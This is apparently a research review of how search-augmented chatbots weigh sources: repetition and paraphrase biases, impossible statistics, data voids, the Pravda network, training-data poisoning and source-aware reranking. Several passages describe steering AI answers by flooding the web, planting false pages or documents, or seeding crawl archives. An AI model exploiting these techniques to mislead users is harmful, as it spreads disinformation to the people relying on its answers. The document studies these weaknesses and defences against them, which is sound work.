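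All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. When both claims had sources, 11 of the 13 preferred claims from government agencies and newspapers to those from individuals and social media users, and government ranked above newspapers overall. This counts against the strongest reading of premise 3, because the models discounted some claims based on their sourcing, in a way many people would consider sensible.

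The models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Popularity could therefore influence an answer both when the ranker selects pages and when the model chooses between them. But the researchers stated the audience figures in the prompt, and web pages rarely show their traffic. A deployed model would have to recognize a popular outlet by name, which the experiment couldn't test because its newspapers were invented.

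Asking a model which source it trusts is an unreliable way to predict its behavior. Schuster and colleagues asked each of the 13 models about 15 pairs of source types. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model stated the same preference that its answers showed, but significantly more strongly. In 38 cases, the stated preference significantly contradicted the model's behavior.

The tables gave no way to tell which version was correct, so the best answer was that the question can't be settled. When this answer was added as an option, nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%, even with the sources shown. The larger Qwen models and Llama 3.1 70B gave it an average probability of 40% to 56%.

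### Repetition can outweigh the source

Models could still favor a less credible source's claim if it appeared more than once. Schuster and colleagues paired claims from a government agency with conflicting claims from social media users, the sources that models favored most and least, and repeated the social media version in three ways. The table shows how far each arrangement shifted the models' choices on average, compared with no repetition.

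| How the social media version appeared | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table, attributed to two users | 6.2 points |

With two separate tables, all 13 models switched to the social media version. Whether the second table came from a new user or the same one made little difference, even though a user repeating a claim adds no evidence. When two users endorsed a single table, the models kept the government version. The models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people vouching for it.

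Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Fine-tuning worked better, cutting one small model's repetition bias by up to 79%.

How often a claim appears may therefore override a model's judgment of sources. A ranker that returns three pages copied from one press release gives the model something like the two identical tables. But real copies usually vary in wording, and *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether rewording matters. The study used 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, each with about nine passages from real web pages. Four models received sets of passages that all opposed their initial answer. Some sets contained distinct passages, and others repeated one passage in different words.

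| Model | Changed its answer, distinct passages | Changed its answer, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Naphade concludes that paraphrasing one argument can be more persuasive than giving independent support. Paraphrases changed more answers overall, but when a model did change its answer, it needed fewer distinct passages (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). The models gave considerable weight to copies, which are weak evidence because they share one origin.

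These figures describe passages that all supported the same position. When the models received the full mixture of passages for each question, only 10% to 22% of their answers changed. Earlier passages had more influence than later ones, and larger models were generally influenced less than small ones. Naphade also removed web addresses and dates, so the models could not have discounted a passage because of its source. The questions were open to dispute, so a changed answer was not necessarily worse.

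Models can't reliably identify which page most influenced their answers. When Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the passage whose removal would change its decision the most, it was right for 26% of the questions. Random guessing among nine passages would be right about 11% of the time.

### Impossible numbers that look rigorous

The way a source presents its claim matters too. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one version, the consensus was that a company keeps about 82% of its customers, but an analyst claimed 49%. The researchers varied how the analyst backed up the claim and measured how far the model's estimate moved toward it:

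SPI = (model's estimate − others' average) / (analyst's figure − others' average)

An estimate of 60% would give (60 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.67, meaning the model moved two-thirds of the way to the analyst's figure.

Some versions gave a plausible method but an impossible statistical result. The analyst reported a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03% from 2,400 customers. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the interval is more than 60 times too narrow. Across the three scenarios, Opus 4.5 had an average SPI of 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.58 and 0.48. On average, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

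When the models reviewed the customer claim alone, they identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the thread, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the customer statistic in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often endorsed the analyst anyway. Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" and then gave the analysis significant weight. The models had more trouble with a subtler error in a marketing scenario, which no model caught more than 23% of the time even when they reviewed it alone.

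A bare claim had little effect on the models, and neither did technical jargon that was wrong for the subject. The models responded to a method that made sense, which is reasonable, but they didn't check whether the numbers could have come from it. Pradhan and Goley traced the processing inside the models and found that agreement among the sources weakened the influence of the method's description in later layers.

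The researchers also tried a checklist that named the exact errors to look for. It lowered Opus 4.5's SPI from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics, but also from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. They describe the overall result as blanket skepticism. That seems too harsh for Opus, since the checklist created a clear gap in SPI between valid and impossible statistics, where there had been almost none. Still, the drop for valid statistics was a real drawback, and no ordinary user would know in advance which errors to list.

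### From the laboratory to deployed systems

Only Walters and colleagues tested the same questions in both live and controlled searches. For seven of nine types of failure, the prompts on which Luna failed in live searches were also more likely to cause failures in controlled ones. But the rates differed, with Luna opening no page in 53.6% of its live searches and only 9.9% of the controlled ones. Controlled tests are therefore a better guide to what kinds of errors deployed systems make than to how often they make them.

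Some of these effects also appear in larger models. The order effect during search appeared in Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 4.5 accepted impossible statistics just as Qwen 32B did. The evidence for the source hierarchy is narrower, because *Whose Facts Win?* tested only open models, 13 in all, and they had to pick an answer without reasoning first. Naphade found the repetition effect with real web text and in one commercial model, but nobody in these studies planted repeated claims in the live search results of a deployed chatbot.

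Tests with invented facts exaggerate how much models depend on their pages for familiar subjects, but they are fair for breaking news, obscure people and new products, where models also have little knowledge of their own to draw on. The documents in Xiao and Yu's invented worlds are harder to defend because they were very short, with a median length of 17 to 18 words, and had no author, date or surrounding detail that might reveal a false claim.

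Unlike Shah and Ozgur's experiment, the studies of order, sources, repetition and statistics described here had no human comparison group. Psychologists have long known that people also find a statement more believable after hearing it twice.

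## Scarcity: questions that few reliable pages answer

A ranking system can only choose among pages that exist. When few or none of the pages on a question are reliable, no way of scoring them will give the model good material. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes this problem for ordinary search engines and defines a data void as a search term for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic".

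### Why any ranker fails in a void

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot where to buy shoes from a small brand that sells only through its own website. The index holds six matching pages: the brand's shop and five scam shops that have copied its photos. If the model reads the top five, even a perfect ranker can give it only one genuine page and four scams. If the brand's site is missing from the index, the model gets five scams however the pages are ranked. More generally, if the model reads the top k pages and only g of the candidates are reliable, with g smaller than k, the reliable share of what it reads can't exceed g/k.

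Giving the model a single page would help only if the ranker could identify the genuine shop, which is hard for a small brand with few links or clicks. A famous brand is safer because department stores, reviewers and newspapers have all written about it.

Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Google and Bing showed counts of tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly listings that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town. Hardly anyone searched for the name. Anyone who published a page about the town and did a little search engine optimization could have reached the first page.

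A void like this can suddenly matter when news breaks. When a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, there was little good material about the town. People on Twitter and Reddit tried to link the attack to Antifa, a left-wing movement, and within hours their claim had reached the first page of results. *Newsweek* then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search pages cut the headline off before the attribution. Ranking reputable outlets higher would have made this worse, because *Newsweek* was one of them.

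Some voids depend on wording. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that a search for "black on white crime" had led him to a white supremacist site. Almost no other sites used that phrase, although reliable crime statistics existed under other names. A search-augmented model might avoid such a void by rewriting the question to search for the official figures. It could also run into one by turning a broad question into a narrow query that matches only propagandists' pages.

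Removing bad pages is not enough, Golebiewski and boyd argue, because new ones can take their place as long as no good page exists.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

A data void is a shortage of good pages, whereas flooding is the deliberate publication of many bad ones. Flooding is easiest in a void, but a campaign can also try to outnumber good pages on a well-covered subject. Poisoning training data means adding false text to the material a model is trained on, so that the model may repeat the false claims even with search switched off.

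Researchers disagree about which of these explains why AI answers draw on the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). The network has so few readers that NewsGuard believes it is aimed at AI models. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. A ranker that rewarded traffic would rank these sites low, so their appearance in AI answers is poor evidence that rankers overvalue popular websites.

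NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It worded each question in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation would. The chatbots repeated the claim in about a third of their responses, rebutted it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%.

A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern.

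| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 450 from 10 chatbots | 416 from 4 chatbots |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral yes-or-no questions |
| What counted as a false answer | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| False answers | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two audits found fairly similar rates of chatbots linking to the network but very different rates of false answers. The wording of the questions probably explains much of that difference. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it.

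Only a third of NewsGuard's prompts were neutral. If those had produced false answers 5% of the time, the leading and malicious prompts would have had to produce them about 48% of the time to reach the overall figure. That is plausible, but NewsGuard did not report results by type of prompt. The two audits also used different chatbots and mostly different claims.

Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard grouped claims the chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. This objection is only partly fair, because NewsGuard scored outright rebuttals separately. But it did count an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim and merely urged caution.

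Neither audit shows that the network caused the false answers. In NewsGuard's data, 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to a Pravda article containing one, and chatbots sometimes linked to Pravda while rebutting the claim. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so the links may understate the network's influence. But Pravda copies its stories, so a chatbot could have found the same claim in the original source. NewsGuard warns that blocking the network's sites would leave those sources in place.

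Alyukov and colleagues think voids explain the links better than manipulation does. They divided their questions into three groups and asked each question 32 times:

| Questions | Answers that linked to Pravda |
|---|---|
| 5 on details found only in pro-Kremlin stories | 20 of 160 |
| 5 adapted from NewsGuard | 14 of 160 |
| 3 on widely debunked claims | 0 of 96 |

The questions covered narrow claims, such as that the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia, and widely debunked ones, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about a third presented the network's stories as one side of "conflicting reports", which is still misleading.

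This pattern fits the void explanation, but the researchers tested only three well-covered questions and did not count the reliable pages for each question. They also copied details from Pravda stories into their narrow questions, so a retriever that matches wording would favor those stories even if good pages were available.

The false answers are harder to attribute to data voids than the links to Pravda are. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to Pravda, while Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that did. Gemini's errors may have come from other websites, its training or guesswork. Its answers also varied the most when the researchers repeated a question.

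Voids and flooding can also work together. A network that translates almost everything Russian state media publishes will be the only English-language source for some of it. If a ranker finds only that network's page, it will return it, even if the network wasn't aiming at voids. Alyukov and colleagues reasonably argue that Pravda isn't, because a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure topics and Pravda doesn't.

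### Russian state media and training data

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state, such as RT, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The share of answers citing state-tied sources was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for one.

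Maristany de las Casas suggests that voids could explain why some topics drew more of these citations than others. Peace talks drew twice as many as refugees did, but a void seems an unlikely reason because news outlets around the world covered the talks. The study also did not check whether the answers were true, and an accurate account of peace talks may well cite a Russian source for Russia's position.

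In *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers train on. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, which is still a tiny number compared with the roughly two billion items in each monthly release.

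DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from these pages because it used Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. Instead, the researchers gave the model the opening of a January 2023 RT article that spread a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. The same method failed for Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

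DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". Its tests show that propaganda enters the archive and that one model memorized some of it. But completing an article when given its opening is very different from stating the article's claim in reply to a user's question. The distinction between search and training matters in practice because, as DFRLab points out, a company can block a website from search at once but must retrain a model to remove what it has learned.

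### More answers, both true and false

With live search, chatbots began answering questions they had previously declined, including ones that few reliable pages cover. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over that year they adopted web search, and their non-response rate fell from 31% to zero.

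NewsGuard's headline leaves out that correct answers also increased. If every answer that wasn't false was a rebuttal, as in NewsGuard's usual scoring, rebuttals rose from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, well short of doubling.

The results also depend heavily on the month chosen. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate of false answers at 20%, only slightly above the figure for August 2024. The failure rate, which includes non-responses, fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. Chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month and then worsened again, so much of the change probably came from which claims were tested. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% in January 2026, based on only ten claims.

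These audits count non-responses as failures, along with false answers. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that Chinese chatbots failed to rebut pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western chatbots. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond.

### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

A chatbot that fails on questions that few reliable pages answer may still do better than the search results a user would otherwise have read. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, compared chatbots with search engines. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or aligned groups since December 2025, and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four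 search engines, three of which also showed AI summaries often enough to analyze.

The chatbots debunked the stories roughly three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyze it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI did not meet this standard when asked about a story that Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

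For the comparison with search, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a results page failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search results, and AI summaries failed more often. But Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, while Bing's summaries, which appeared for fewer than half of the questions, usually did not debunk them.

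AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines listed them. The chatbots' advantage therefore probably came from how they judged their sources, or from also finding a rebuttal. For example, when asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Claude's failed answers contained more state-aligned sources than its successful ones. Those sources may have misled it, or they may have been more common on questions with few good pages.

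Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the queries were rare and unlike normal use. The second objection is a good reason not to treat NPR's percentages as error rates for everyday searches. But the Bing study cited in Google's antitrust case found that rare queries make up a large part of search. Most of them would have nothing to do with propaganda, and nobody has measured how many have few reliable pages that answer them.

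In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. This is the most direct evidence on scarcity, but NPR doesn't give the size of the effect. Wack and other researchers also found that adding fact-checking articles to the training data may greatly improve models' answers, so a reliable page on a question that few others cover could help even when a model doesn't search.

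NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories in the NPR test, and some were months old. False stories are harder for chatbots to handle in their first hours. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video that researchers linked to a Russian group. The video falsely accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct in October 2026, and more than 850,000 people viewed it on the first day. The next morning, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the accusation. The pages that the AI Overview cited didn't mention the matter, so ranking them differently could not have supplied a rebuttal.

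### Everyday voids

When no other page covers a subject, one person can get AI search tools to repeat a false claim. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating his claim, although Claude did not. Because no other page discussed the subject, the stunt is weak evidence about questions that other people have written about.

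Local elections produce voids with more serious consequences. In September 2026, NewsGuard analysts published an audit in *Politico* of partisan websites designed to look like local newspapers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), seven chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2% of 168 answers, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The citation rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT.

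NewsGuard built the prompts around 12 of these sites, so the rate for ordinary election questions is probably lower. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that labels unreliable sources in chatbot answers, which gives it an interest in the result. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period, so the difference may not reflect political bias in the chatbots.

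A partisan site can report facts accurately and still mislead by leaving things out. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan congressional race cared about affordability. At the top of its answer, ChatGPT credited the Democrat, Sean McCann, with the most detailed published plan and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann. Even if the plan was real, the comparison depended partly on who had published pages about each candidate.

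Other election errors were plainly factual. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every U.S. county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Across more than 3,000 guides, the reporters often traced incorrect information to inaccurate websites that seemed to have been made with AI.

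*How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026), also from the *Post*, found that ChatGPT cited a tiny site called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers to election questions, and Copilot cited it in 75%. The site's founder had used AI agents to compile information on thousands of candidates from across the web, and he wanted chatbots to use the result. A site like this has an advantage in retrieval because it gathers the information in one place, so it can match a question better than any official page. Reliable information may exist, but it may be scattered across many pages that each answer only part of the question.

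In these cases of partial scarcity, the choice of search system can still affect which sources appear. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the lookalike news sites that ChatGPT cited.

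## Credibility signals and reranking by source

If reliable and unreliable pages both answer a question, a ranker can rank the reliable ones higher based on who published them. This requires a credibility rating for each website and a rule for combining that rating with the page's similarity to the question.

### What the ratings measure

Raters judge a site's general practices and don't check every page. NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. Sites that score below 60 count as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check grades factual reporting on a 10-point scale where higher is worse, and *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* explains that a score of 7 or more means "low" or "very low" factual reporting.

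*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings. The table shows how five of them score three American outlets, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The sixth is the Iffy index, a list of 1,388 unreliable sites.

| Rater | Sites rated | Chicago Tribune | Fox News | Common Dreams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
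| NewsGuard | 8,178 | 0.92 | 0.57 | Not published |
| A list compiled by researchers | 4,767 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 3,216 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| A panel of professional fact-checkers | 60 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Lin and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems too strong a description of the lowest figure. The raters agree more about which sites are better than about how high each site should score. A ranker that excluded every site below 0.60 would drop the *Chicago Tribune* if it used the fact-checkers' scores but keep it if it used any other rater's.

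To get a single score for each site, Lin and colleagues estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones and then combined the ratings from every source except NewsGuard, which does not let researchers publish combined scores that include its ratings. The list covers 11,520 sites, and many researchers now use it to measure quality. Its creators acknowledge that any bias all the raters share will also be in the combined score.

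### Sites that nobody has rated

Even the combined list leaves out most of the web. Yang found that it had ratings for 71.5% of the news sites that AI systems cited, and that those sites received 80.8% of the news citations. But only about 9% of all citations in that data went to news sites, so rated news sites received about 7% of the total.

Coverage is often worse elsewhere. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found ratings for 40.9% of the British and American outlets in its sample of Google results, and excluded Brazilian outlets from the quality analysis because most had no rating. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of the corrective notes that users add to posts on X, could score the cited sites in only 20.6% of the notes.

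NewsGuard (2026) says that the 35,000 sources it has rated account for more than 95% of engagement. The ratings may cover a smaller share of the sources cited by AI search, which often cites sites that few people visit.

A ranker has to give unrated sites a default weight, and that default affects more sites than the ratings do. A low default would push down the genuine shop of a small shoe brand, while a high one would let through the scam shops that copied its photos.

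### Language models as raters

Language models could cheaply fill these gaps in credibility ratings. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave nine models only the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1 or mark it as unknown. The models date from 2024 because the researchers later updated the study.

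Only 3,077 of the sites (41%) received a rating from all nine models. Less popular sites were more likely to go unrated, and the expert lists also have gaps among these sites. Among models from the same company, the larger ones declined to give a rating more often, while the smaller ones made more errors. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

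On the sites that all nine models rated, the models agreed more with one another (average rank correlation 0.79) than with human experts (0.50). Yang and Menczer suggest that the models learned from the same descriptions of news outlets in their training data. If so, averaging several models' ratings would remove little of the error, because the models would tend to be wrong about the same sites.

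A deployed system could read a site's pages before rating it, which might improve on these results. Companies may already ask their models to do something similar. Yang and Menczer mention leaked instructions that tell chatbots to consider the quality and credibility of sources when they search, though the companies haven't confirmed them.

### Charges of political bias

Conservative critics in the United States accuse raters of marking down right-leaning sites. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found that sites further to the right do tend to score lower on Lin and colleagues' list, with a correlation of −0.35. This doesn't settle the dispute, because either biased raters or a real difference in accuracy would produce that correlation.

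NewsGuard replies that its criteria are transparent and apolitical. One of its two founders, Gordon Crovitz, was a conservative opinion writer for the *Wall Street Journal*, though that is weak evidence of how its journalists apply the criteria.

Some left-wing sites also score badly. The fact-checkers gave the progressive site Common Dreams 0.03 and Fox News 0.48. In the combined list, the liberal site Daily Kos gets 0.41 and Fox News 0.53. Yang and Menczer also describe a 2019 experiment by Pennycook and Rand in which people rated news sites in line with their own politics, but the combined ratings from both political sides correlated strongly with the experts' ratings. This suggests that the experts' ranking is not just one party's opinion, although bias could still affect the scores of particular sites.

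The case against using language models as raters is stronger. Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert rating from each model's rating, and for seven of the nine models the difference was significantly higher for left-leaning sites than for right-leaning ones. These models therefore added their own political bias to any bias in the expert ratings. Telling a model to answer as a political independent reduced its bias and brought its ratings closer to the experts'.

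### A reliable site and a true claim

A credibility rating works like an average over everything a site publishes. Suppose one site's claims are right 95% of the time and another's 70%, and the two disagree on a question where exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that the first site is right and the second wrong is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, and the chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. The first site is therefore right in about 89% of such disagreements.

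A source's credibility rating is useful when a ranker has no other information about two pages, but it usually has more. Suppose a user asks how many European Championships Spain has won. A respected newspaper's article from 2016 gives the number as three, and a fan site updated last week gives it as four. The publication and update dates are much better evidence here than the credibility ratings.

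Low-rated sites also publish plenty of accurate material. Lin and colleagues note that these sites often republish stories from agencies such as the Associated Press. Demoting such a copy loses no information if the original is in the index, but it may lose the only available version if the original's publisher blocks AI crawlers.

Credibility ratings for whole sites are least informative where anyone can publish. A single weight for YouTube, for example, would apply equally to a university lecture and a conspiracy video. Lin and colleagues left YouTube, Facebook, Medium and WordPress out of their comparison because people don't normally consider them news sites.

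### Multiplying similarity by a source weight

The simplest way to use ratings is to multiply:

score = similarity × r(s)

Here r(s) is the weight of source s, usually between 0 and 1. Suppose a page from a poorly rated site has a similarity of 0.82 and a weight of 0.6, and a page from a well-rated site has a similarity of 0.70 and a weight of 0.9. The first scores 0.82 × 0.6 ≈ 0.49 and the second 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the well-rated page moves ahead, which helps if it is also the correct one.

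The same rule can promote a page that hardly answers the question. An official page that barely fits, with a similarity of 0.60 and a weight of 1.0, scores 0.60. A specialist's blog post that answers the question correctly, with a similarity of 0.85 and a weight of 0.5, scores 0.43. Even with a similarity of 1, the blog post would score only 0.50 and rank below the official page.

When a reranker multiplies each page's similarity by a weight for its source, the source can mostly decide the order, because the weights vary more than the similarities do. Page A outranks page B only if A's similarity divided by B's is greater than B's weight divided by A's. The candidates have already passed a similarity test, so their similarities may differ by a factor of only 1.5 or so. If the weights differ by a factor of two or three, they usually outweigh that difference.

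One fix is to reduce the weights' influence by raising them to a power below 1. With a power of 0.45, the well-rated page in the first example still wins, by 0.67 to 0.65, and the blog post now beats the official page by 0.62 to 0.60. But the first example is ranked incorrectly at any power below about 0.39, and the second at any power above 0.50, and a power that works for both might fail on a third question.

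Google's ordinary web ranking already uses a site quality score, which HJ Kim described to the Justice Department, for a similar purpose. OpenAI lets developers block a site, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

### A test on 120 health documents

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the multiplication rule on 120 health documents, each labeled with its type of source. They chose the weights by judgment:

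| Type of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organization's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

For each of ten queries, the system took the 15 most similar documents, multiplied their similarity scores by these weights and kept the top five. Mean precision@5, the share of those five that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

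Documents only had to be on topic to count as relevant, so this gain is not evidence that the results became more truthful. It is also odd that weighting by source improved topical relevance. Presumably, most of the relevant documents happened to come from highly weighted types of source.

The better test of truthfulness used ten documents with false or misleading medical claims that the researchers had planted in the collection. All ten had the low-weight labels "user-generated" or "AI-generated", so reranking should have pushed them down easily. But their share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose on two of the ten queries.

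Larger differences between the weights improved precision up to a point. On four of the queries, precision was 0.50 without weights, 0.55 when the weights spanned a range of 0.25, and 0.80 when they spanned 0.65 or 0.89. The researchers call their results exploratory. They did not have a model write answers from the documents, so the effect on answers is unknown.

### Rating facts instead of sites

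Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, avoid site ratings altogether. Their system splits each document into short facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". A language model rates each fact's credibility from 0 to 10 using what it already knows. The system then scores the fact as follows:

reliability = α × similarity + (1 − α) × credibility

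The best value of α was 0.4, which gives credibility somewhat more weight than similarity. If credibility were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and each site were rated as a whole, the formula would still rank the official page (0.84) above the specialist's blog post (0.64). But if the model rated the credibility of the blog's correct fact at 0.9, that fact would score 0.88 and rank above the official page.

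A second model links the best facts into a chain that answers the question. One test question was which cartoon character, created in 1934, a University of Oregon official got permission to use in a handshake deal with Walt Disney. The answer is Donald Duck, but a planted document contained the false claim that the deal was for Mickey Mouse. The system ranked the fact about Donald Duck first and answered correctly.

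Jiang and colleagues tested the system on three sets of 1,000 questions that need facts from more than one document. They added one false document to the Wikipedia articles for each question. In the "ideal" setting, the researchers gave every Wikipedia article a credibility score of 10 and every planted document a 1. In the other setting, a model estimated the scores. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B on one question set, HotPotQA.

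| Method | Ideal scores | Estimated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores added to the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| ReliableRAG, giving the model the chosen facts | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ReliableRAG, giving the model the facts' source documents | 55.1% | 32.3% |

Without any credibility scores, the model answered 49.9% of questions correctly when there was no false document and 19.3% when there was one. Even estimated scores recovered much of that loss. Most of the recovery came from telling the model how credible each document was. ReliableRAG's more elaborate method added less than two points on this question set, and about four and six and a half points on the other two.

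The ideal setting shows how much accurate credibility scores would help, but nobody has such scores for the web. When a model estimated the scores instead, ReliableRAG's best result on HotPotQA fell from 55.1% to 40.3%. Better rating models should narrow the gap. In a simplified version of the test, accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3% when the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B replaced GLM-4-Flash as the rating model.

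The researchers also measured how well GLM-4-Flash could tell good material from bad. Given one Wikipedia article and one planted document, it would rate the article higher about 86% of the time. For single facts, the figure was only 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 67% may understate its ability, because some facts in the planted documents were true. GLM-4-Flash had also written the planted documents, so it might do better or worse on falsehoods written by others.

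A rater that relies on its training data can underrate a correct fact that is newer than that data, as can a retriever with outdated training data.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Another approach is to estimate how reliable sources are from how often they agree with one another. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called RA-RAG, which needs no human ratings or questions with known answers.

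The system first generates a set of test questions from the documents. For each question, it gets a separate answer from each source, using only that source's documents, and a source without relevant material answers "I don't know". All the sources start with equal weight, and the system takes a vote on each question. It then calculates how often each source agreed with the winning answer, ignoring the cases of "I don't know", and sets the source's new weight to

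v = N × (share of agreement) − 1

where N is the number of sources. It repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

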